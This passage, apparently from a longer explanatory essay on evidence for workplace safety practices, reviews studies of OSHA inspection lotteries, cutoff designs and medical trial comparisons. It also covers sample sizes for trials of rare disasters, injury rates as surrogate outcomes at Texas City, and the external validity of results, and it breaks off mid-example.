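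Most attempts to measure the effect of safety inspections fail because of how inspectors choose workplaces. They often visit after an accident or a complaint, so the inspected workplaces are more dangerous to begin with. Comparing each workplace with its own past can be just as misleading, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whether or not anybody visits (regression to the mean).

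Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, examined workplaces whose injury rates put them at the top of OSHA's list for inspection. Four years later, the average rate at these workplaces had fallen by half, from 19.1 to 9.5 cases per 100 full-time workers, although inspectors had visited only 30 percent of them under this inspection program. Some of the fall reflected a general decline in injuries, but a before-and-after study of the inspected workplaces would have attributed most or all of it to the inspections.

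From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but not chosen. The study used workers' compensation claims instead of employers' own logs, and included only single-site companies, which avoided spillover between sister sites. Relative to the comparison group, injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. There was no sign that inspections harmed employment, sales, credit ratings or the companies' survival.

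The published 95 percent confidence interval for injuries, −0.177 to −0.021, appears to be on a log scale, since its midpoint of −0.099 converts to exactly the reported 9.4 percent reduction. If so, the interval represents a reduction of about 2 to 16 percent, rather than 2.1 to 17.7 percent, and the interval for costs represents a reduction of about 8 to 40 percent. Inspections probably helped, but the benefit could have been small.

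Levine told Congress that he and his colleagues had analyzed the inspections "the way scientists analyze a clinical trial", but the US Department of Labor's Clearinghouse for Labor Evaluation and Research (CLEAR) classed the study as nonexperimental and rated its causal evidence as moderate. The researchers knew which companies Cal/OSHA had drawn but not the full pool it had drawn them from, so they had to build a comparison group from uninspected companies in the same industry and region with a similar number of employees. CLEAR points out that some of these companies might have been drawn but not inspected, because inspectors had some discretion.

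That puts a study with "randomized" in its title at level III-2 on the NHMRC ladder. CLEAR classified the study correctly, but it is stronger evidence than the level suggests. Random selection removed the link between accidents and inspections that had undermined much earlier research, and the two groups had similar injury levels and trends beforehand. There was still a smaller risk that inspectors had skipped certain companies for reasons related to safety. This case shows why *Including non-randomized studies on intervention effects* (Reeves, Deeks and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, recommends focusing on specific features of a study's design instead of its label.

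### The federal lottery: 3 percent or 9 percent?

From 1999 to 2014, federal OSHA ran a larger lottery as part of an inspection program called Site-Specific Targeting. Each year it used a survey of 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces to list the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates, followed by a secondary list of about 7,000. If a local office could not inspect its whole list, it entered the number of inspections it could manage, and software drew that many workplaces at random. Researchers could later identify both the workplaces that were drawn and those that were not. Workplaces did not learn that they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so those not drawn had no reason to behave differently.

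Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that funded the research, reports that among 13,251 workplaces, those drawn for inspection had 3 percent fewer injuries requiring days away from work over the year of the lottery and the next three (p = 0.07). This result comes from the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, and Arnold Ventures considers it highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. In the published article, however, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) report that each inspection led to 9 percent fewer serious injuries over five years, or 2.4 fewer per workplace.

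Both figures come from the same lottery, and they differ mostly because they measure different things. The 3 percent is the effect of being *drawn* for inspection, which trialists call the intention-to-treat effect. It includes workplaces that were drawn but never inspected, sometimes because inspectors could not find them. Dropping these workplaces would undermine the comparison, because nobody can identify their counterparts among those not drawn. But including them means the 3 percent understates the effect of an inspection on a workplace that gets one.

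About 80 percent of the workplaces drawn were inspected within that period. Dividing the 3 percent effect by 0.8 gives about 4 percent for those actually inspected, which Arnold Ventures also reports. That calculation assumes OSHA inspected none of the workplaces that weren't drawn, but 24 percent of them were inspected within the next three years, often because they appeared on a later list. The lottery therefore raised the chance of inspection by only 80 − 24 = 56 percentage points, and dividing 3 by 0.56 gives an effect of a little over 5 percent.

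The published article also adds a fourth year of follow-up, and over this longer period the intention-to-treat effect was 3.5 percent. The appendix gives the share of workplaces that OSHA had inspected under the program by the end of each year:

| Years after the lottery | Drawn | Not drawn | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 0% | 18 |
| 1 | 73% | 6% | 67 |
| 2 | 76% | 17% | 59 |
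| 3 | 78% | 24% | 54 |
| 4 | 78% | 28% | 50 |

The gap averages about 50 points, and 3.5 / 0.50 = 7 percent. Timing could account for the rest. If an inspection begins to prevent injuries only in the following calendar year, the relevant gaps are 0, 18, 67, 59 and 54 points. These average about 40 points, and 3.5 / 0.40 is almost 9 percent. This arithmetic only approximates the article's statistical model, but it shows how the same events can produce estimates of both 3 percent and 9 percent.

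Dividing by 0.40 magnifies the margin of error as much as the estimate, so the larger number is not stronger evidence. The 95 percent interval around the 3.5 percent runs from about 0.2 to 6.6 percent. Dividing that interval by 0.40 as well gives an effect of an actual inspection anywhere from nearly zero to about 17 percent. The close match with California's 9.4 percent is reassuring about the direction of the effect, but the similarity in size could easily be luck.

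It also doesn't matter much that the four-year analysis falls just below the usual threshold of p = 0.05 and the three-year analysis just above it, because the effect of being drawn barely changed. The researchers first planned three years of follow-up. They switched to four after learning that OSHA had inspected fewer of the workplaces that weren't drawn than expected, which made a longer window more informative, and they posted the revised plan publicly in January 2016.

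The study was otherwise sound. About 15 percent of the workplaces had no later injury data, but the share was about the same among those drawn for inspection and those not drawn. Uninspected workplaces just above the cutoff for the list had no fewer injuries than workplaces just below it, so the threat of inspection alone does not seem to have affected safety. When the researchers excluded workplaces that OSHA had ever cited for bad record-keeping, the effect of being drawn rose slightly, to 4 percent.

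### A planned trial that settled little

The Department of Labor had also commissioned a trial of the same program, reported in *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016). The trial randomly divided 2,520 worksites into three groups in 2011. Worksites in one group received a letter warning of their high injury rates, those in another received the letter and an inspection, and those in the control group received neither. The evaluators found no statistically significant effect of either treatment.

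The inspections may still have reduced injuries. Earlier research had suggested a reduction of about 3 percent, and the evaluators could rule out only reductions larger than 40 percent. Because of problems with implementation and data, they also added a second study based on OSHA's injury-rate cutoffs. The planned trial sits at level II of the NHMRC hierarchy, above the California study, but it adds much less to what is known about inspections.

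### Comparing workplaces on either side of a cutoff

Li and Singleton evaluated the federal program without using its lottery. In one cycle, OSHA put workplaces on the primary list if they had more than 15 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers that led to days away from work, restricted duties or a transfer. A workplace with a rate of 15.1 went on the list and one with 14.9 generally did not, though the two were probably about equally dangerous and a single sprained back could have accounted for the difference. In a regression discontinuity study, researchers compare units just above such a cutoff with units just below it, and attribute any sudden jump in outcomes to the treatment that depends on the cutoff.

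Here the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection without guaranteeing one, so Li and Singleton had to divide one jump by another:

effect of an inspection = jump in the injury rate at the cutoff / jump in the share inspected

At the cutoff, the share of workplaces inspected rose by 22.7 percentage points and the later injury rate dropped by about 0.4 cases per 100 workers. Dividing the drop by the rise (0.4 / 0.227) gives an estimated effect of inspection of about 1.8 fewer cases per 100 workers, a reduction of roughly 20 percent in the rate for workplaces near the cutoff.

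The method fails if employers can manipulate which side of the cutoff they fall on. They had little opportunity to do this because they reported their injuries before OSHA set the cutoff, and Li and Singleton found no suspicious cluster of workplaces just below it. The result is weaker in other ways. The reduction appeared in the first calendar year after the inspection cycle but not in later years. Li and Singleton found no significant effect on the total number of cases or on cases involving days away from work, the outcome Johnson and colleagues used. When they restricted the data to a single year, as Peto and colleagues had done, the effect was small and insignificant.

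Johnson and colleagues used the cutoff method to check their lottery result. Workplaces just above the primary cutoff were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it and had about 7 percent fewer serious injuries, which implies that an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 22 percent. This is more than twice the lottery estimate of 9 percent. They offer two possible explanations. The cutoff estimate applies only to workplaces near the cutoff, and it covers one year after the inspection, while the lottery estimate averages over a longer period in which the benefit may fade. Sampling error could also explain the difference, since the cutoff estimates are imprecise enough to be compatible with 9 percent.

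The NHMRC hierarchy has no separate level for regression discontinuity, and a reviewer would presumably place it at level III-2. But if nobody can manipulate the cutoff, workplaces just on either side of it are assigned almost as if by lottery. The design's main weakness compared with a real lottery is that it doesn't estimate the effect on workplaces further from the cutoff. How far any result applies to new workplaces is a separate question.

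### How often the two kinds of study agree in medicine

Health researchers have enough studies to compare randomized and observational estimates on a large scale. *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs* (Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2024), a Cochrane review, combined 34 reviews that had compared the two on the same questions, covering 2,869 randomized trials and 3,924 observational studies. For each question, the reviewers divided the trial estimate by the observational estimate, so a ratio of 1 means the two agree. The average ratio was 1.08 (95 percent interval 1.01 to 1.15). If the odds ratio from observational studies were 0.80, for example, the odds ratio from trials would on average be about 0.86.

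Averages can hide errors in individual studies, so this result doesn't by itself justify abolishing the hierarchy. If observational studies exaggerated half of all effects by 30 percent and understated the other half by as much, the average ratio would be about 1 even though every study was wrong. In 11 of the 34 reviews, the two kinds of study did not agree on average. Toews and colleagues rated the certainty of their finding as low, because many of the reviews had weaknesses and the results varied more than the team could explain.

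A comparison confined to drugs shows the scatter more clearly. Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions* (2024), examined 346 meta-analyses and also found no consistent difference on average. But in 130 of them (38 percent), the randomized and non-randomized studies led to different statistical conclusions. Some of these differences are only noise from small studies, but in 54 of the meta-analyses (16 percent), the results of the two kinds of study differed by more than chance would explain.

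That scatter matters to someone deciding about a single intervention, because her error won't be averaged out with other people's. The figures also come from health care, where observational researchers often have detailed records of how sick each patient was. Researchers seldom know as much about how well a company is run, so the agreement may well be worse for organizations.

### When rank matters and when execution matters more

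A study design's rank is most informative when the outcome helps decide who gets the intervention and the true effect is small. Inspections meet both conditions. Injury rates at the most dangerous workplaces halved within four years, mostly without an inspection, while an inspection seems to prevent about a tenth of injuries. A study that counted even a fraction of that fall as an effect of inspection would be badly wrong, and a larger sample would not correct the error. CLEAR's *Research Synthesis* (2014) covered 27 studies of OSHA's enforcement. It rated none as high in causal evidence and only five as moderate. Most of the others compared workplaces that differed from the start.

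The same document includes a design that became less reliable when OSHA changed how it scheduled inspections. Some researchers compared workplaces that OSHA inspected early in the year with those it inspected late, reasoning that an early inspection has more months in which to prevent injuries. This was sensible in the 1970s, when the timing was more or less arbitrary. After a Supreme Court ruling in 1978, OSHA began to inspect the more dangerous workplaces first. CLEAR rates results from before the change as moderate evidence and later ones as low, though they use the same method.

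Once researchers have dealt with selection bias, how well they carry out a study matters more than where its design ranks in the evidence hierarchy. The planned federal trial had an impeccable design but too little information to detect a plausible effect. LaMontagne and colleagues also randomized, but they relied on managers' own accounts. The California researchers had incomplete randomization but a better source of injury data than most of their predecessors. Readers of a trial of organizations should find out how many sites took part, how many followed their random assignment, and who recorded the injuries.

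### Inspection is not a safety management system

All these researchers tested visits by government inspectors, so their results do not show whether an SMS prevents injuries. An inspector walks through the site, looks for hazards, and can impose fines. In Li and Singleton's study, an inspection near the cutoff led to about five additional citations and $6,156 in penalties on average. Inspectors also talked with managers about the strengths and weaknesses of the employer's safety system, so better management may account for part of the benefit. Nobody has separated that part from the effect of being told to fix a particular machine. Under GRADE, this evidence is indirect for an SMS and would lose at least one level.

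Researchers have studied inspections more than most other regulatory measures. Bondebjerg, Filges and colleagues (2023), in *Occupational health and safety regulatory interventions to improve the work environment*, mapped the studies in this field and found 21 on inspection, compared with seven on incentives for compliance, a category that includes certification. One reason may be that agencies have far more workplaces to cover than inspectors, which makes a lottery a natural way to allocate visits. Companies, by contrast, usually adopt a safety management system (SMS) by choice or because a law applies to all of them at once.

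Voluntary adoption is particularly hard to evaluate when a program admits only workplaces with good results. Levine discussed OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognize workplaces with good safety management and accept only those with injury rates below their industry's average. Suppose that 100 companies with average rates adopt the recommended methods, and that the methods do nothing. Two years later, some companies will have below-average rates by chance, and only they can join. Members will therefore appear to have improved since adopting the methods. The OHSAS 18001 study avoids this particular problem because certification did not depend on a workplace's injury rate.

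A regulator that intends to require an SMS could learn much more by phasing in the requirement and drawing lots for the order. It would need far fewer than 13,000 workplaces if the effect were as large as the 20 percent estimated for OHSAS 18001. The California study, with 818 companies, had a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a simple comparison of about 200 similar companies over a similar period would have a standard error of about 8 points, small enough to detect a 20 percent reduction roughly four times out of five. If only half the chosen companies really adopted the system, the difference between the groups would halve, and the regulator would need about 800 companies.

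## When the harm to be prevented is rare

Researchers could measure the effect of inspections because ordinary injuries are common. Airlines and chemical companies, however, adopt safety management systems largely to prevent crashes and explosions. Most organizations never have one of these accidents, so a trial that used them as its outcome would have to be enormous.

### How many organizations a trial would need

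Suppose 1 in 1,000 organizations has a disaster each year, and a new practice halves the risk. Researchers randomly assign organizations to adopt the practice or not, and count disasters. Let r₀ be the yearly rate without the practice (0.001), r₁ the rate with it (0.0005), and n the number of organization-years in each arm of the trial. Following 100 organizations for ten years would give 1,000 organization-years.

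Rare, independent events roughly follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance of a count equals its average. The standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is therefore:

SE = √((r₀ + r₁) / n)

For a result to be significant at the 5 percent level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. The researchers also want 80 percent power, which means detecting a real effect four times out of five. For that, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.8 in total. Setting r₀ − r₁ equal to 2.8 × SE and solving for n gives:

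n = 2.8² × (r₀ + r₁) / (r₀ − r₁)²

n = 7.84 × 0.0015 / 0.0005²

n = 7.84 × 6,000 ≈ 47,000

The trial needs about 47,000 organization-years in each arm, or 94,000 in total. A thousand companies would take 94 years to supply them, and an industry with as few companies as frontier AI development could never supply that many.

For a practice that halves a risk, the formula simplifies to n ≈ 47 / r₀, so the trial has to run until about 47 organizations without the practice have had the accident. This is feasible for moderately rare events. *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems* (Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott, 2006) examined 15,430 American facilities that hold dangerous chemicals and must report accidents to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The facilities reported 1,970 accidents in five years, or about one per facility every 40 years. A trial of a practice that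 halved this rate would need about 1,800 facility-years in each arm, or 3,700 altogether, which about 740 facilities could supply in five years.

Most of those accidents were far from catastrophic, though. They killed 32 workers in all, so at most 32 of the accidents were fatal. A trial that counted only fatal accidents would need at least 113,000 facility-years in each arm, so all of these facilities would have to take part for nearly 15 years.

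### What a clean record is worth

Managers often point to years without a disaster as evidence that their system works. If the yearly risk is r, the probability of n years without an accident is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest risk that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95 percent level, is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 / n

Under the statistical rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n years, the upper 95% confidence limit on its yearly risk is about 3/n. A plant that has gone 30 years without an explosion could therefore still have a yearly risk as high as 1 in 10. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 years without an explosion.

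A clean record is also weak evidence that a practice helped. An organization with a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of disaster has a 98 percent chance of going 20 years without one. If the practice halves the risk, that chance rises to 99 percent.

Investigating the accidents that do happen cannot make up for their rarity. Rosenthal and colleagues quote a guidance document for Europe's rules on chemical hazards, which attributes more than 85 percent of reported accidents partly to failures of the management system. But the figure has no comparison group, and inspectors might find similar failures just as often if they looked as hard at plants that had never had an accident.

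Trends across a whole industry are also hard to interpret. In 1992 OSHA began to require management systems for dangerous chemical processes, and it projected an 80 percent reduction in risk within six to ten years. Accident reports for 1995 to 1999 showed no significant trend. Rosenthal and colleagues still believe that effective management systems prevent accidents, and suggest that many companies did not have one. They may be right, but they concede that the regulations provide no way to tell an effective system from an ineffective one in advance. Without a way to do that, any accident can be blamed on an ineffective system, and the theory cannot be tested.

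### Medicine's warning about surrogates

Researchers who cannot count the harm itself have to rely on a surrogate outcome. Doctors have long used such substitutes, and one of their worst mistakes in doing so involved irregular heartbeats. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them expecting them to save lives.

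The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this expectation in the late 1980s. Researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patients who responded to continue the drug or take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of two drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent).

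The extra beats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs could also cause fatal heart rhythms, and counting extra beats did not reveal that risk. A good surrogate must therefore predict the harm, and interventions that improve the surrogate must also reduce the harm.

### Do injury rates predict disasters?

The usual surrogate in safety is the rate of worker injuries. People who rely on it argue that a company careful enough to prevent falls will also be careful with its reactors. Skeptics reply that the two kinds of accident have different causes. Often only one safeguard, such as training or a handrail, protects a worker from a fall, while an explosion usually requires several safeguards to fail, sometimes over months.

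Of the 14 studies of catastrophic accidents that Thomas reviewed, only four used objective measures. He reports that in one of these, a study of British offshore platforms, management commitment was associated with fewer accidents. But Rosenthal and colleagues' summary of the same study shows that in its second year, commitment was associated with *more* dangerous occurrences.

In *Measures of Safety Management Performance and Attitudes to Safety*, Hurst and colleagues (1996) compared accident records at six hazardous sites in four European countries with scores from an attitude survey and an audit of process safety management. According to Thomas, the audit scores did not predict either lost-time injuries or loss of containment (the escape of a hazardous substance from its pipe or vessel). He infers that everyday safety and process safety may be largely unrelated.

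Six sites are too few to support that inference. Rosenthal and colleagues estimate that a British site of this kind reports a loss of containment about once every ten years. At that rate, six sites would together report about three losses over five years, too few to show whether even a perfect audit could predict them. Hurst and colleagues themselves judged the accident data poor.

An earlier study had a more encouraging result but even less data. Williams and Hurst (1992), in *A Comparative Study of the Management Effectiveness*, assessed two technically similar sites and predicted that one had about twice the major-accident risk of the other. The companies' data suggested about a twofold difference in occupational safety, broadly in line with the prediction. With only two sites, however, a random guess would rank them correctly half the time. The study also checked the predicted major-accident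 risk against injuries rather than actual major accidents.

The largest test is by Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (*Linking OII and RMP data*, 2008). As their 2007 manuscript describes, they matched the EPA's accident reports for 1996 to 2000 with OSHA's injury records for 1,086 facilities. Fifty-three facilities had an accident that caused a death, an evacuation, an order to shelter indoors, environmental damage, or at least $100,000 in property damage. The injury rate at these 53 was 24 percent lower than at the others (2.62 injuries and illnesses a year per 100 workers, compared with 3.46).

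Confounding explains at least part of this odd result. Poultry processors have many injuries but relatively small stocks of dangerous chemicals, while the reverse is true of petrochemical plants. Elliott and colleagues therefore gave each facility a hazard score. For every chemical on site, they counted how many times the legal reporting threshold would have to double to reach the largest quantity held, and then added up the results:

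total hazard = sum of log₂(largest quantity held / threshold)

A facility would score 2 if it had one chemical at four times the threshold or two chemicals each at twice its threshold. After adjusting for this score, the researchers found no significant relationship between injury rates and either these accidents (p = 0.09) or accidents in which someone was hurt (p = 0.14). There was weak evidence that facilities with more than ten injuries a year per 100 workers had more accidents in which someone was hurt. High injury rates may therefore be a warning sign, but the study does not support treating low rates as reassuring.

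Thomas summarizes this in his text as "no real relationship", although the researchers wrote of "only weak evidence" for one, and his own appendix follows their wording. The distinction matters because there were only 53 accident sites. If the half of facilities with fewer injuries really had half as many accidents as the other half, a study of this size would still miss the difference about three times in ten. Most of these accidents were also much smaller than the disasters that people fear, so they are themselves partly a surrogate for those disasters.

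Injury rates are a weaker surrogate for the risk of explosions than extra heartbeats were for the risk of death before CAST. Doctors knew that extra heartbeats predicted death, but nobody has shown convincingly that a low injury rate predicts freedom from explosions, let alone that a program which reduces injuries also prevents explosions.

### Texas City

The explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City shows what can happen when managers trust this surrogate. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without draining any. The tower overfilled, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapor exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

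Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told a visiting BP executive that its injury rate was the "best ever". But loss-of-containment incidents had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP's formula counted each death as a single injury, so the deaths of three workers at the refinery in 2004 could hardly affect the rate. Senior executives considered intervening further, but held back because injury rates had improved.

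The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, examined safety at BP's five American refineries. It concluded that BP had improved personal safety but had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe. Panel member Isadore Rosenthal also worked on the study of 1,086 facilities, so the two sources are not entirely independent.

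CSB found that OSHA's focus on workplaces with high injury rates had likewise drawn the regulator's attention away from rarer, catastrophic accidents. The inspection lottery described earlier was part of that approach, and a refinery with few injuries would never have entered it.

One disaster is enough to refute the belief that a plant with few injuries must be under control, but it can't show how often a low injury rate is misleading. The investigators also knew the outcome, and other refineries may have had more leaks in those years without exploding.

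### Measures closer to the explosion

Texas City also had better warning signs. An obvious one is loss of containment, which must happen before a vapor cloud can explode. It is also common enough to count. If the incidents were independent, chance would hardly ever produce a rise from 399 to 607, so a single large site could detect a change within a couple of years. A raw total can still mislead because a small drip counts as much as a large release, so analysts would do better to count large releases separately.

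Near misses are events that could have become accidents but did not. In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups in the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the instrument that measured it. Workers did not report these deviations. The vent system had also been involved in eight earlier incidents. Three were missing from all of BP's databases, and staff investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents.

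A count of near-miss reports therefore mixes two things:

reports = near misses × share reported

If near misses fall from 100 to 80 a year while the share reported rises from 30 to 60 percent, the number of reports rises from 30 to 48, and the plant looks more dangerous although it has become safer. Fear reduces reporting. The refinery's business plan for 2005 warned that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences. One remedy is confidentiality. JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, describes a program for American offshore oil and gas in which companies send reports to a statistical agency whose original data courts cannot subpoena. Another remedy is to avoid relying on reports. The refinery's computers had automatically recorded the high liquid levels, but its managers did not review the records.

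Barrier tests are even more direct. A barrier is a safeguard such as an alarm or a relief valve, and a tester can check it without waiting for an emergency. At Texas City, the high-level alarm did not sound, and the level indicator showed the liquid falling as the tower overfilled. Staff had already reported faults in that indicator, a sight glass and a pressure valve. If barriers fail 10 percent of tests and a practice halves that rate, a trial would need only about 430 independent tests in each arm, compared with 47,000 organization-years for a trial that counted disasters.

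Testers should record which barriers fail together as well as the average failure rate. Suppose an explosion requires three barriers to fail, and each fails 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together 1 time in 1,000. Now suppose a tenth of plants are so neglected that each barrier fails half the time, while at the other plants each fails 1 time in 18. The average failure rate is still 1 in 10, but all three barriers fail together about 1 time in 80, almost always at the neglected plants. Budget cuts can create this pattern because they weaken maintenance, training and staffing at once.

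All these measures become less reliable when managers' pay depends on them, but ignoring them also has drawbacks. In 2003 BP stopped using the completion of process-safety tasks to calculate bonuses at Texas City. The completion rate fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004. Tying bonuses to the measure again might have raised the rate without improving safety, since the CSB found that workers there had checked off critical startup steps that nobody had carried out. Surprise tests by outsiders are harder to fake than paperwork.

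### Checking a substitute against real accidents

Rosenthal and colleagues propose a practical way to find out which measures predict accidents. Researchers would take 100 facilities that had a certain type of accident and 100 similar ones that did not, and compare their scores on a survey, an audit or a near-miss system. This case-control design is efficient because researchers don't have to wait for accidents. If half of the accident facilities had failed a barrier test beforehand, compared with 30 percent of the others, about 90 facilities in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

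The scores should come from before the accident, because workers who have just lived through an explosion will describe their managers differently, and the company may already have replaced the faulty alarm. Researchers could get barrier test results from old maintenance records and near misses from stored control system data, which do not depend on anyone's willingness to report. For loss of containment, they could check whether sites with many small leaks later have more large ones. Rosenthal and colleagues would also follow the same facilities for another five years to see whether the scores predict later accidents.

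Such a study would identify good predictors, but a good predictor can be a poor surrogate, as extra heartbeats were. To justify using a measure as a surrogate, researchers would need to test several interventions that improve it and see whether accidents also fall. Doctors trust blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes because many trials of different drugs measured both. In the chemical industry, reportable accidents are frequent enough to count, so regulators could get similar evidence if they phased in new requirements by lottery. Inferring that fewer reportable accidents mean fewer disasters on the scale of Texas City would still depend on understanding how such disasters happen.

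That understanding can be very useful when the surrogate is close to the accident in the causal chain. The Texas City explosion began with an overfilled tower, so a practice that prevents overfilling removes one route to such an explosion, even if no trial has measured explosions as an outcome. Fewer sprained ankles would not give the same assurance that a practice helps prevent explosions.

CAST shows where this argument can fail. Extra heartbeats also seemed close to the fatal event, but the drugs that suppressed them caused deaths in another way. Similarly, an automatic shutdown that prevents overfilling might make workers restart the unit twice as often, and startups are especially dangerous. Researchers should therefore also identify and measure new hazards that an intervention could create.

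GRADE raters can take this into account when they judge indirectness. Suppose a well-run randomized trial found that a management practice reduced failures in surprise barrier tests. Raters might reasonably lower its certainty as evidence about explosions by one level, to moderate. If the trial had measured only injuries, they should lower it by two levels, to low.

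## Predicting whether a practice will work in a new organization

A trial may count the right accidents and find that a safety practice prevents them, but a manager at a company outside the trial still has to work out whether the practice will prevent accidents at their own company. This is the problem of external validity. A study's rank in an evidence hierarchy does little to solve it, because the rank reflects how well researchers established an effect in the places they studied. GRADE raters can lower their confidence in the trial's estimate because of indirectness, but doing so doesn't give them a better estimate.

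### The missing premises

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and her co-author Jeremy Hardie examined this problem in a 2012 book, one chapter of which also appears in Cartwright's *Evidence*. They argue that "it worked there" supports "it will work here" only as part of an argument with three premises:

1. The practice worked there.
2. The practice can play the same causal role here as it did there.
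3. The support factors it needs are present here, for at least some people or sites.

In this argument, a practice "works" if it helps somebody, even if it harms others. Predicting that it will help on balance, or by a certain percentage, requires further premises.

A support factor is a condition that must be present for a practice to have its effect. Confidential incident reporting, for example, prevents accidents only if workers trust the promise of confidentiality, someone reads the reports, and a manager with a budget repairs the faults. If repairs are unfunded, the company can budget for them. But if a plant's accidents come from corrosion inside sealed pipes, workers have nothing to report, so reporting has no causal role in preventing those accidents, however much trust or money the company adds.

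Even an excellent randomized trial supports only the claim that the practice worked where it was tested. Organizations such as the Campbell Collaboration check such claims carefully, but Cartwright observes that there are "no warehouses" of evidence for the other two premises. The conclusion is no more secure than its weakest premise. Suppose a manager is 90 percent sure that the practice worked in the trial, 70 percent sure that it can play the same causal role at her company, and 60 percent sure that the support factors are present. If these judgments are independent, the chance that she is right about all three is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 38 percent. A second trial that made her 99 percent sure of the original result would raise this to only 42 percent. If she instead looked into the support factors and became 95 percent sure that they were present, it would rise to 60 percent.

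### A nutrition program in two places

Cartwright and Hardie's main example begins with a World Bank-funded project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that supplied extra food and taught mothers how to nourish their children. It covered rural areas with about 9 million people, and malnutrition there fell significantly. The Bank's evaluators attributed half to three-quarters of the decline to this project and other nutrition programs in the same areas. Bangladesh copied the design in the 1990s. According to a Save the Children assessment, malnutrition after six years was as common in the project areas as outside them, although caregivers in the project areas knew more about caring for children.

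Cartwright, in *Evidence, External Validity and Explanatory Relevance*, describes what seems to have gone wrong. Many families gave the child the food in place of the child's usual share, which went to someone else. Mothers in rural Bangladesh also had less control over meals than mothers in Tamil Nadu, because men did the shopping and a mother-in-law who lived with the family was in charge of its food. "Teach the mother" had worked in Tamil Nadu because mothers there decided what their children ate. "Teach whoever controls the child's food" might hold in both places.

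Safety practices can fail to transfer when a company copies a job title without the authority that goes with it. A safety manager may be able to halt production at one company but only write memos at another, so a description of the practice should include the manager's authority as well as her title.

The evidence for this account is weaker than its fame suggests. Cartwright and Hardie ask readers to imagine a randomized trial in Tamil Nadu, but the evaluators' actual estimate combines the project's effect with that of other programs, so the original success is somewhat uncertain. Only a sizeable minority of the Bangladeshi women lived with their mothers-in-law, so mothers-in-law cannot explain the whole failure. Analysts also found these explanations after the project had failed, when plausible explanations are easy to find. The example still supports its logical point even if some details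 are wrong, because no trial in Tamil Nadu could have shown who controlled the food in Bangladesh.

### The trouble with "similar enough"

Official guidance often recommends looking for evidence from similar places. The US Department of Education, for instance, advised schools to rely on trials in settings like their own. Cartwright and Hardie find this advice too vague because any two places are similar in some ways and different in others.

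Requiring similarity can also be far too strict. Moving to Opportunity was an American experiment that helped families in poor neighborhoods move to better ones. Some of its researchers warned against applying the results to other people unless their families, homes and reasons for moving were similar. The participants had lived in high-rise public housing in the mid-1990s, had wanted to move, and had been organized enough to complete an application. If all of that has to match, hardly anyone can use the results. Cartwright and Hardie also complain that this list of characteristics has no clear rationale. It leaves out the cities where the families lived and includes no explanation of why the other characteristics matter.

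Some simple algebra identifies what does have to match. Cartwright and Hardie write the outcome at each site as a sum of contributions, and the practice contributes

a × b × x

where x is 1 if the site has the practice and 0 if it doesn't, b represents the support factors at that site, and a is a constant. Random assignment makes the rest of the sum equal, on average, in the two groups. The difference between the groups is therefore

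average effect = a × (average of b)

If the practice plays the same role in a second industry, it will have the same average effect there only if the average of b, which represents the conditions that determine how well the practice works, is the same. Two industries can match in size, technology and workforce and still differ in b. A company would also do better to have good conditions everywhere than to reproduce the trial's mix of good and bad ones. The average can also hide differences between sites. A practice that cuts accidents by 20 percent at half the sites and raises them by 20 percent at the other half may appear to have no effect.

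### The transport formula

If researchers know which condition matters, they can recalculate a trial's result for a different population. The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, explain this with an imaginary trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment's effect depends on age, the researchers can take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

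P\*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

The symbols have these meanings:

- y is the outcome, such as a site having a serious incident within a year.
- x is the practice, and do(x) means that somebody introduces it everywhere, as opposed to observing the sites that chose it.
- z is the condition on which the effect depends.
- P is a probability in the population studied, and P\* is a probability in the target population.
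- The vertical bar means "given".
- Σz means that one calculates the product for each value of z and adds up the results.

Suppose a confidential reporting scheme cuts incidents by 40 percent at sites where managers act on reports and has no effect where they don't. Without the scheme, every site has a 10 percent chance of a serious incident each year. Managers act on reports at 80 percent of sites in the trial, but at only 25 percent of sites in the sector considering the scheme.

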